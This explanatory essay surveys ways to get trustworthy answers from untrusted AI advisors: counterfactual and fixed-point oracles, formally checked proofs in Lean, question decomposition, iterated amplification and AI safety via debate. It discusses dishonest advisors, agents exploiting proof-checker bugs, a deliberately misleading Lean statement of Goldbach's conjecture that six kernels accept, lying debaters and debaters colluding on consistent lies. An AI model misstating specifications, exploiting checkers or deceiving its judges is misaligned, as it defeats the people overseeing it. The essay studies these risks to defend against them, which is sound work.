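A counterfactual oracle would avoid the problem by reporting the probability that the start-up succeeds if nobody hears the answer, which is 0.4 in Heitzig's worked version of the example. But when the founder and her investors hear "0.4", their reactions lower the probability to about 0.31. Heitzig objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false by the time anyone can use the answer, and that the founder knew when she asked that it would be. This is like the conditional question about the patient's kidneys,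 except that here reading the answer makes the condition false.

The objection seems right for forecasts that people intend to act on and that their actions will affect, but it is much weaker elsewhere. If the founder wants a baseline to compare her plans against, 0.4 is informative. The objection doesn't apply to Dai's contest entries, which deliberately ask about the world without the answer. For many other questions, the two readings have the same answer. For example, what the doctor reads has no effect on whether the patient's liver clears drug A.

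Bengio and colleagues handle the start-up case in two steps. The Predictor estimates the chance of success for each announcement that the Scaffold might make, which is a well-defined question each time. The Scaffold then looks for an announcement q that the Predictor would still endorse once people have heard it:

q = Q(success | the Scaffold announces q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the example 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all pass. When several candidates pass, the Scaffold chooses by criteria that people have written down and audited, such as the lower predicted probability of harm. When none passes, it can settle for the one that comes closest. A rule that counted the failure of a business as a harm would presumably announce 0.9. The founder might be delighted, but whoever wrote that rule has made a decision about her company.

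Heitzig thinks that any such choice is a lever that a capable system could learn to pull, and he wants to leave nothing to choose. He has no objection to the influence itself, since people consult oracles in order to be moved by what they hear. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, and the set has to satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the start-up's probability of success if people act as though the answer had been C′. Anyone who hears a set may narrow it down and act on some part of it. Whichever part they act on, the resulting probability must lie in C, and every value in C must be one that acting on some part of C would bring about.

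Requiring only that the reaction to C lie in C wouldn't be enough. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass that test. They have no member in common, so there is no smallest set that passes, and the oracle would again have to choose. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" also always passes.

The stronger equation may also have several solutions, but one of them is always contained in all the others. Adding values to C never removes reactions from the right-hand side, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operation on sets with this property always has a least fixed point, meaning a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. Heitzig proposes this set as the answer.

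We can build it up from nothing. In Heitzig's worked example, people react to the middle of the range they hear, and the more uncertain the answer is, the closer the outcome moves to 0.4:

| Round | What people might act on | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no answer | 0.40 |
| 2 | also 0.40 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| 3 | also 0.31, or 0.31 and 0.40 together | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 |

Continuing the process, Heitzig gets a set that contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points between there and 0.40. The set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.40, below the precarious value of 0.8, and never crosses it.

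This approach loses considerable precision. The founder asked for one number and got a range with an irregular tail, and the answer leaves out the two outcomes she would most like to hear about. Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest solution that includes every self-fulfilling number and the no-answer baseline. In this example it runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which is little better than declining to answer.

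The results are simpler if the oracle can only answer with unbroken intervals. Suppose that higher announcements never lead to lower outcomes, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that announcing its individual numbers would produce. The interval then runs from the outcome with no answer to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. The company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment would have made a profit of 6 if no prediction had been announced, so the interval is "between 6 and 10.5". The counterfactual oracle answers 6, which is wrong as soon as people read it. When an answer has no effect on the outcome, Heitzig's set shrinks to a single number, so users get a less precise answer only when the answer affects the outcome.

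It is less clear that the rule keeps anyone from influencing the outcome. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react, the start-up's probability of success is about 0.22 if the oracle announces the smaller set and about 0.41 if it announces 0.10 to 0.90. Whoever chooses between the two rules therefore nearly doubles or nearly halves the founder's chances. Heitzig would reply that people make this choice once, in advance and for all questions, so the oracle can't influence it. That addresses his worry about hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues can say much the same of their audited criteria, and their Scaffold at least gives the founder a number.

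Either way, someone has to estimate how people would react to announcements they never hear. Nobody can score these estimates directly, because only the answer the oracle actually gives is followed by an outcome. Heitzig lists the problem as open.

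## The view that we should ask for answers a machine can check

For some questions, a program can test any answer, and on this view we should ask an advisor we don't trust only those questions. If an answer passes the test, we can accept it even if the advisor is dishonest, and we don't need to know what the advisor wants or how its developers trained it.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose we ask which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order won't find one that divides it until the 23rd. Someone who is told the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap between finding the factors and checking them widens quickly for larger numbers. A laptop can multiply two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from the product in any practical time.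 An advisor couldn't mislead us about the factors, because no other pair gives the right product.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered an extreme version of this idea in *Asking Precise Questions*. He imagined a box "as smart as a million Einsteins" that solves only precisely specified problems. The user writes a program that scores every input, and the box looks for the input with the highest score. The user can't ask for a program that plays Go well, but can ask for one that beats a particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap.

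The box might then return a player that wins by exploiting a bug in its opponent and loses to every competent human. Many programs would pass her test, so a dishonest advisor could choose among them for reasons of its own. It has no such choice in the factoring test, which only one pair of factors passes. The advisor's honesty matters unless every answer that passes the test would serve the asker.

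The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a less formal version in *The NP genie*. (NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.) His genie answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person, even one who doesn't trust the genie. It could say where to look for the wreck of Malaysia Flight 370, for example. Aaronson adds that if the genie points to nothing, we learn that no such evidence exists. That holds for a genie that always helps when it can, but an untrusted advisor may be withholding evidence.

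A commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, objected that people are poor checkers. The plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans people expect to solve it, and an adversarial genie could exploit the difference. Replacing the human judge with a program removes this problem only if the program tests for what people actually want.

Most research questions don't have an answer like 83 and 97. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. Their benchmark therefore requires an AI system to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures with a formal proof, written out so fully that a computer can check every step. A formal proof can also establish that no suitable object exists, which a program that tests objects can never confirm.

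This format suits yes-or-no questions. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question of how many colors it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match into three conjectures, one each for 5, 6 and 7, because mathematicians have ruled out every other number. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements maintained by Google DeepMind, instead leaves a blank for the number in questions such as "What is the smallest n with property P?" and requires a proof that whatever fills the blank is correct. A solver could write "the smallest n with property P" in the blank and prove only that some such n exists. The proof would be valid, but the answer wouldn't tell anyone what the number is, so a person still has to look at what is in the blank.

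### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Reading the code at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

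Nobody had to read it to find out whether the theorem was true. Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof, after people had established four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
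- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem proved at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The first of these was easy because people had already done the work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. So the question was fixed, and experts had examined it, before any AI system answered it.

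*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein's team also checked this version, and six kernels accepted it.

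Using six kernels guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but he still wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. People also have to protect the computer that runs the check, since Lean code can execute other commands while it compiles. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an inert export, which can't execute commands.

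### What a proof checker leaves to people

A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Whether that statement is the one somebody wanted is a separate matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write it in Lean is

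for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this statement as meaningful, but it is false because it omits the condition that a, b and c must be greater than zero. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An advisor asked to prove or disprove the statement could return a correct one-line disproof, and a careless reader would conclude that Fermat was wrong.

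A Lean expert would spot that mistake at a glance, but other mistakes are harder to find. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it could be proved, since a classification with a wrong definition would probably be false.

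The formal statement may also differ from the claim that people read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

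Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a written argument may remain unchecked even when the formal statement is correct and has a valid formal proof. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean statement came from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so people outside OpenAI had set the question. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. The Lean proof is therefore enough for someone who wants to know only whether blow-up happens, but anyone who reads the written proof to learn why is relying on an argument no machine has checked.

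Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that the task is harder than any standard computational problem. So no program can translate every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still read one formal statement and decide that it is the right translation.

### AI systems that proved something else

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124, one of about a thousand problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom collects on a website. The problem is about sets of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 are one such set, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set, every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of its bases, with each power of each base used at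 most once.

Whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power matters a great deal. If it does, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and each is at most one more than the sum of those before it. Brown's criterion then implies that every positive whole number is such a sum. If the powers must start at d¹ or higher, the list begins 3, 4, 7, and the criterion fails at the first number. This harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor.

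Aristotle proved the easier version. In Anh Nguyễn's online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom wrote that Erdős had asked both versions, the harder one in the original paper, and might have miswritten the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". The formal statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

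Problem 728 had a similar gap. It asks how large a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. With no further restriction, we can set a = n. Both expressions then equal n!·b!, and a + b − n equals b, which can be any number. One way to exclude such cases is to require that a and b be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that the wording on the website was vague, and that Kevin Barreto announced an AI proof of one reading of it on 4 January 2026. Participants in the site's forum decided this was only a partial result and settled on what the question should have been. The AI systems proved that version two days later.

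The answer to part of Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved that part for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density. Someone who asked for a yes or no without choosing a definition could have received either answer, with a valid proof.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 such errors, which they sort into mistakes in translation, conditions that the original author left unstated, and originals that were themselves wrong. When they audited 100 statements from one released set, they found at least 14 that were wrong. Seven had minor errors, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weakened statements are the most dangerous for someone relying on an advisor, because a checker will accept a proof of the weaker statement even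 if it doesn't prove the intended one.

People who inspect automated provers' results on the collection mostly find misstatements rather than discoveries. This is partly a selection effect. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open statements are easy only because they were misstated, and a prover solves all 30 but only 10 of the rest. Then three-quarters of its proofs are of statements that nobody intended. If it could solve 500 of the rest, the share would fall to about 6%. Some collections also contain fewer misstatements than others. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures about integer sequences that one AI system had resolved and found no misstatements, but adds that some of the other conjectures in the set are probably misstated.

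These mistakes were accidental, but a dishonest advisor could make one on purpose if it wrote the formal statement itself. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If a statement requires two primes whose sum minus the target is 0, rather than two primes whose sum equals the target, then 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upward. For a target of 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0. Karazoupis's misleading statement used a truncation of this kind, and all six kernels accepted its proof. The person asking should therefore write the statement, or at least get it from someone other than the advisor.

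### Formal specifications for AI systems

Some researchers want to apply the same method to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes that a powerful system should come with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The developers would then not need to trust the system or understand how it works inside.

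Suppose the hospital's advisor writes the program that controls a pump delivering drug A. The program is a mathematical object, so a proof can establish that it never orders more than 10 milligrams in an hour, whatever buttons the nurses press. The proof would be useful, and the hospital could check it without trusting the advisor. But to prove that the pump won't harm the patient, the hospital would also need a model of what 10 milligrams does to this patient, assurance that the motor does what the program orders, and a definition of harm. The proof can't supply any of these, and an error in any of them could make the proof worthless.

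Critics object that most questions people want advice on resemble the one about the patient rather than the one about the program. In the discussion under *Asking Precise Questions*, one participant suggested that a perfect optimizer could help solve protein folding and model the plasma in a fusion reactor. Another replied that nobody could yet describe the relevant physics well enough to state the major problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology precisely. "Should I tell the patient tonight?" seems even harder to state precisely.

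One reply in that discussion is that people could build up to harder questions by using some of the box's answers to learn how to make vaguer ideas precise. The commenter's hunch was that people could at some point extend what they can describe precisely just by asking precise questions. Another reply is that formal proofs now take much less work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Software that once took too much work to verify, such as the pump's program, may soon be easy to verify.

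The second reply is more convincing for software than for medicine. Writing proofs now takes little work, but people still have to read the statements being proved, and medicine has no equivalent of Mathlib, a library whose definitions experts have agreed on. If the advisor helps to write the definitions, as the first reply suggests, its honesty matters again unless someone can check its drafts. Mistakes in a safety specification are also harder to notice than mistakes in a classification of groups. A wrong definition would probably have made the classification impossible to prove, but a safety requirement that omits some kinds of harm is easier to prove than the correct one.

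This method covers a small but valuable part of what people want to ask. It works best for mathematics, software and computer hardware, where the thing being checked is already defined formally. For claims that have no short formal proof, some researchers propose that two AI systems debate the answer in front of a judge.

### Checked but not understood

Long before the Riemann proof, a commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* imagined the box producing an inscrutable 100-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that would be harder to understand than proving the hypothesis directly. The actual proof was far longer. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated in classical terms and didn't prove. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true and could say exactly what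 it meant, but couldn't yet explain why it was true.

Some mathematicians think machine checking misses the point of a proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable AI proofs use up the limited attention this requires. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself by studying the argument.

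Their complaint matters less to someone who only wants advice. The hospital can use a verified bound on the pump's dose as long as its staff understand the bound, even if none of them follow the proof. The complaint matters more when people want to go beyond the question they asked. When Sothanaphan turned the formal proof of Problem 728 into ordinary mathematics, with help from ChatGPT and others on the forum, Tao noticed that the argument gave a stronger result than the one it had been used to prove. Sothanaphan also extracted a more general theorem that settles two other Erdős problems. The machine check of the original proof had revealed neither result.

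## The view that hard questions should be broken into parts a person can check

A doctor might ask an AI advisor, "Should I tell the patient tonight?" Nobody can state this question formally, so no program can check the answer. But the doctor may be able to check answers to smaller questions that bear on it, such as whether the patient has asked for the results or whether a relative can be there. Some researchers therefore want people to draw on an advisor's knowledge by asking small questions like these.

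People already do something similar when they talk. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, describes conversation as an attempt to answer a large question by answering smaller ones, which may be relevant to it only given what the speakers already take for granted.

### What makes a smaller question worth asking

Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, treats the move from a larger question to a smaller one as a kind of inference. Its premises are the larger question and any statements the asker already accepts. The inference is valid if it meets two conditions:

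- If the larger question has a true direct answer and the accepted statements are true, then the smaller question has a true direct answer too.
- Every direct answer to the smaller question, together with the accepted statements, narrows down the larger one. That is, it guarantees that the truth lies in some shorter list of the larger question's direct answers.

Suppose someone wants to know whether Andrew left for Chicago or New York, and asks whether he left for the US. The answer must be "yes", which rules out neither city, so the question fails the second condition. A doctor would break the first condition if she went from "Is drug A safe?" to "Is drug A safe because the liver clears it or because the kidneys do?" If A is dangerous, the true answer to her first question is "no", but her second question has no true direct answer.

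A smaller question can meet both conditions without being a subquestion in the strict sense. A strict subquestion is one that any complete answer to the larger question would also answer. Knowing which airline Andrew used may reveal where he went, even if knowing where he went wouldn't reveal the airline. AI researchers call both kinds of question subquestions.

Several valid steps from one question to the next can lead to a question that couldn't validly be reached in one step. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether drugs A and B are both safe. Going straight to "Is A safe?" isn't valid, because B might still be dangerous, so "yes" wouldn't narrow anything down. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, handles such cases by putting another question in between. Here that question is "Which of A and B are safe?", with the answers "both", "only A",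 "only B" and "neither". Each of these settles the doctor's question, and either answer to "Is A safe?" cuts the four to two, so both steps are valid.

This problem goes away if every answer to a smaller question, together with the accepted statements, settles the larger one outright. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (2018) calls such steps regular and notes that they can be chained. Hard questions seldom allow this, so anyone who breaks one into parts, and those into further parts, should record the intermediate questions. Otherwise, a checker won't be able to tell which question a small answer was meant to help settle.

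### One decomposition in full

Wiśniewski (2017), in *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, works through the question "Where did Andrew leave for: Paris, London or Rome?" The asker accepts four premises:

1. Andrew left for Paris, London or Rome.
2. If he flew with Air France, he left for Paris.
3. If he did not fly with Air France, he did not leave for Rome.
4. He left for London if and only if he flew with British Airways or Ryanair.

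She asks whether he flew with Air France. If he didn't, she asks about British Airways and then, if necessary, Ryanair. Wiśniewski writes down all four premises, but in an ordinary conversation the questioner would probably mention none of them. The last column gives the unstated assumptions each conclusion would then depend on.

| Replies so far | Conclusion | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|---|
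| Air France: yes | Paris | Air France would have taken him only to Paris (premise 2) |
| Air France: no | Paris or London | He went to one of the three cities, and only Air France would have taken him to Rome (1 and 3) |
| Then British Airways: yes | London | British Airways would have taken him only to London (4) |
| British Airways: no, Ryanair: yes | London | Ryanair would have taken him only to London (4) |
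| All three: no | Paris | Nothing else would have taken him to London (4), as well as 1 and 3 |

One step needs no premise. Once she is asking "British Airways, Ryanair or neither?", she can safely take the airlines one at a time.

Now suppose Andrew took the train to London. She gets three true replies of "no" and concludes that he went to Paris. She could have verified every reply and still been wrong, because premise 4 is false. The premises also rule out Rome before she asks anything, so no series of replies leads there, even though Rome is a possible answer to her question.

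Wiśniewski proved that if the main question has a true direct answer and every premise is true, some path through any plan built this way leads to a true direct answer and uses only true statements. Each conclusion also follows logically from the premises and the replies, so if a conclusion is wrong, a premise or a reply must be false. A checker therefore only has to look for the error among the premises and replies, provided that somebody has written the premises down.

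In Wiśniewski's terms, this decomposition is dynamic because each question depends on the previous reply. Asking separately whether drugs A, B and C are safe is a static decomposition, and three people could check the answers at the same time. A dynamic decomposition can require fewer questions, but a wrong early reply may lead the asker to skip the question that would have exposed it.

### Iterated amplification

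Answering a hard question might require answering thousands of small ones. In 2018, Ought, a research organization, proposed that people could answer them, an approach it called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

In the same year Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed handing the subquestions to an AI assistant and training the assistant on the result. They call the method iterated amplification:

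1. A person receives a question and puts a subquestion to a copy of the assistant.
2. After seeing the reply, she asks another, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. Then she writes her own answer to the original question.
3. The developers train the assistant to give that answer by itself.
4. They start again with the improved assistant.

At first the assistant replies at random, so the person can answer only questions she could have answered alone. The assistant learns to answer those. With its help she can answer slightly harder questions, which the assistant then learns to answer too. To save her time, the developers also train a second model to imitate how she chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and they use this model to produce most of the training data.

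In one of their test problems, someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 cards 40 times, and the question is where a particular card ends up. Looking up the effect of one shuffle is easy. To find the effect of 40, the questioner asks where the card goes in 20 shuffles, and then where a card starting from that position goes in 20 more. With an assistant that can handle 20 shuffles, the questioner can therefore answer questions about 40. Once the assistant has learned to answer those itself, the questioner can use it to answer questions about 80.

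If training goes well, the final assistant approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would have answered. But it answers in a single step, possibly by a completely different method, and the developers discard the decomposition after training. So a user of the finished assistant doesn't get parts to check. She could ask it the subquestions again and see whether its answers are consistent, but consistent answers can all be wrong.

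Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, including the shuffles and finding the shortest route through a network. No people took part, and a short program chose the subquestions. For the shortest route, the program asked the assistant for the first stop, confirmed that a direct link led there, asked for the remaining distance and added one. If there was no such link, it recorded a question mark instead of an answer. This check takes little computation and allows for an assistant that might give any answer, but it detects only an impossible first stop, so a needlessly roundabout one would pass.

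The assistants learned all five problems almost as fast as assistants trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls per problem to the program that chose the subquestions. This was good evidence that the training process is stable without anyone supplying answers to the hard questions. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it was no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world questions.

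Their example of a real question is which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. They would ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then keep breaking those questions down to matters such as typical delays and the interest rate on the debt. The replies don't have to settle the question, because the assistant can learn from even a slightly better answer.

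That is a much lower standard than Wiśniewski's, and it lacks his guarantee. "What could go wrong?" has no list of possible answers, so nobody can confirm that a reply is complete. Someone also has to weigh cost against usefulness, which is a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues hope that the assistant will learn the person's values from how she combines the replies.

The method also depends on the person asking the right questions, at least until the assistant is good enough to suggest subquestions itself. If the doctor doesn't think to ask whether drug A interacts with something the patient already takes, the copies of the assistant won't be prompted to mention it.

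### Debate, move by move

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having an opponent find the weak point. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hope that training both to win will make them honest, because they expect that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

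For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. There are 18, but Alice says 19 because she counts 57. The judge doesn't want to test all 64 numbers, so Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left for the judge to test.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
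|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge, who has checked six additions and one number, finds that 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. Doubling the range would add only one round, so a dispute about numbers of up to 300 digits would take about a thousand rounds. If Alice had said 18, Bob would have had no winning reply.

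The judge never looks at most of the range. She relies on Bob to pick the right half each time, which is reasonable because he loses if he doesn't. This is the main difference from amplification, where the person has to combine the answers to all her subquestions. This reliance also explains why a debater who changes her argument halfway through must lose. In another example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

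In the prime dispute, the total for a range is exactly the sum of the totals for its halves, so a lie can't rely on a hidden premise. Few real disputes are like this. Irving and colleagues say that debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it isn't clear whether it gives the right result otherwise. For example, a doctor who weighs ten faint signs that a drug is harming a patient isn't adding them up. Alice could concede that each sign is weak, and Bob could be right that together they are alarming.

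The judge may also reach a verdict she can't interpret. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether a statement about "free functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that it follows and name the winner without learning what the theorem is about.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with AI debaters, which used images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the judge might believe. The 74.4% figure is probably the fairer comparison with 59.4%,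 because in both cases the judge was choosing among all ten digits. Making the liar commit to a direct answer before the debate began helped the honest player a good deal.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To estimate how far debate might reach, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that can check only short arguments. More exactly, H runs in polynomial time, so the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters can have any amount of computing power. For a yes-or-no question q, with Alice arguing for "yes", the questions H can decide depend on who gets to speak:

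| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" when | Problems H can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H accepts q | P |
| Alice, once | there is an x such that H accepts (q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Both in turn, for polynomially many moves | there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … such that H accepts | PSPACE |

Factoring a number belongs in the second row because Alice gives the factors and H checks them by multiplying. PSPACE, in the last row, is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and running a simulation for exponentially many steps. Computer scientists widely believe it is far larger than NP.

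The proof is short because it uses the standard theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be written in the form in the last row. Alice picks the values that come after "there is" and Bob picks those that come after "for every". If the true answer is "yes", Alice has a first move that leaves her a good reply to anything Bob does, and so on to the end, so she wins with perfect play. Otherwise, Bob wins with perfect play. H only has to look at the finished debate.

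To play perfectly, Bob has to know how many primes each half of the range contains, so that he can dispute the right half. For 300-digit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps. Under the theorem, the designer can also choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a hospital has to rely on the doctors it has. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only".

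*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents later protocols that reduce the computation the honest debater needs to a polynomial number of steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a different difficulty, in which both debaters may know that some part of an argument is wrong but neither can tell which part.

### An objection from learning

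Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this theory is about the wrong kind of superiority. A problem counts as hard in complexity theory if no efficient method solves every case of it, including the most awkward ones. Real AI systems run on physical computers, and Lechner and colleagues think that such systems are unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that are hard for NP, let alone for PSPACE. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may look like an exception. They suggest that it has instead learned something about the proteins that nature actually produces. (The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't contradict this. Proving one very hard theorem is different from having an efficient method for every case.)

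If they are right, the hospital's advisor knows mainly from learning on a great many patients that drug B is dangerous, and theories of debate should be about learning. The earlier theory shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and a judge rules on whether the arguments have established that answer. At the start, the debaters know a set of ways in which the judge might rule, but not which one she uses. They see her verdicts but never the correct answers. The researchers count how many wrong answers the debaters propose before they learn.

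They prove that in some cases opposed debaters can never learn the answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who wants to find out how the judge thinks will sometimes make an argument just to see how the judge rules, which a debater who only wants to win may not do. They therefore propose studying a cooperative version of debate, in which one debater raises objections in good faith and both try to reach the right answer.

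This might suit an advisor that people already trust. If they don't trust the advisor, it removes their main protection, since Bob exposes Alice's errors only because he gains by it. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it, arguing that nobody could define honesty in advance and that the two might agree on a consistent set of lies.

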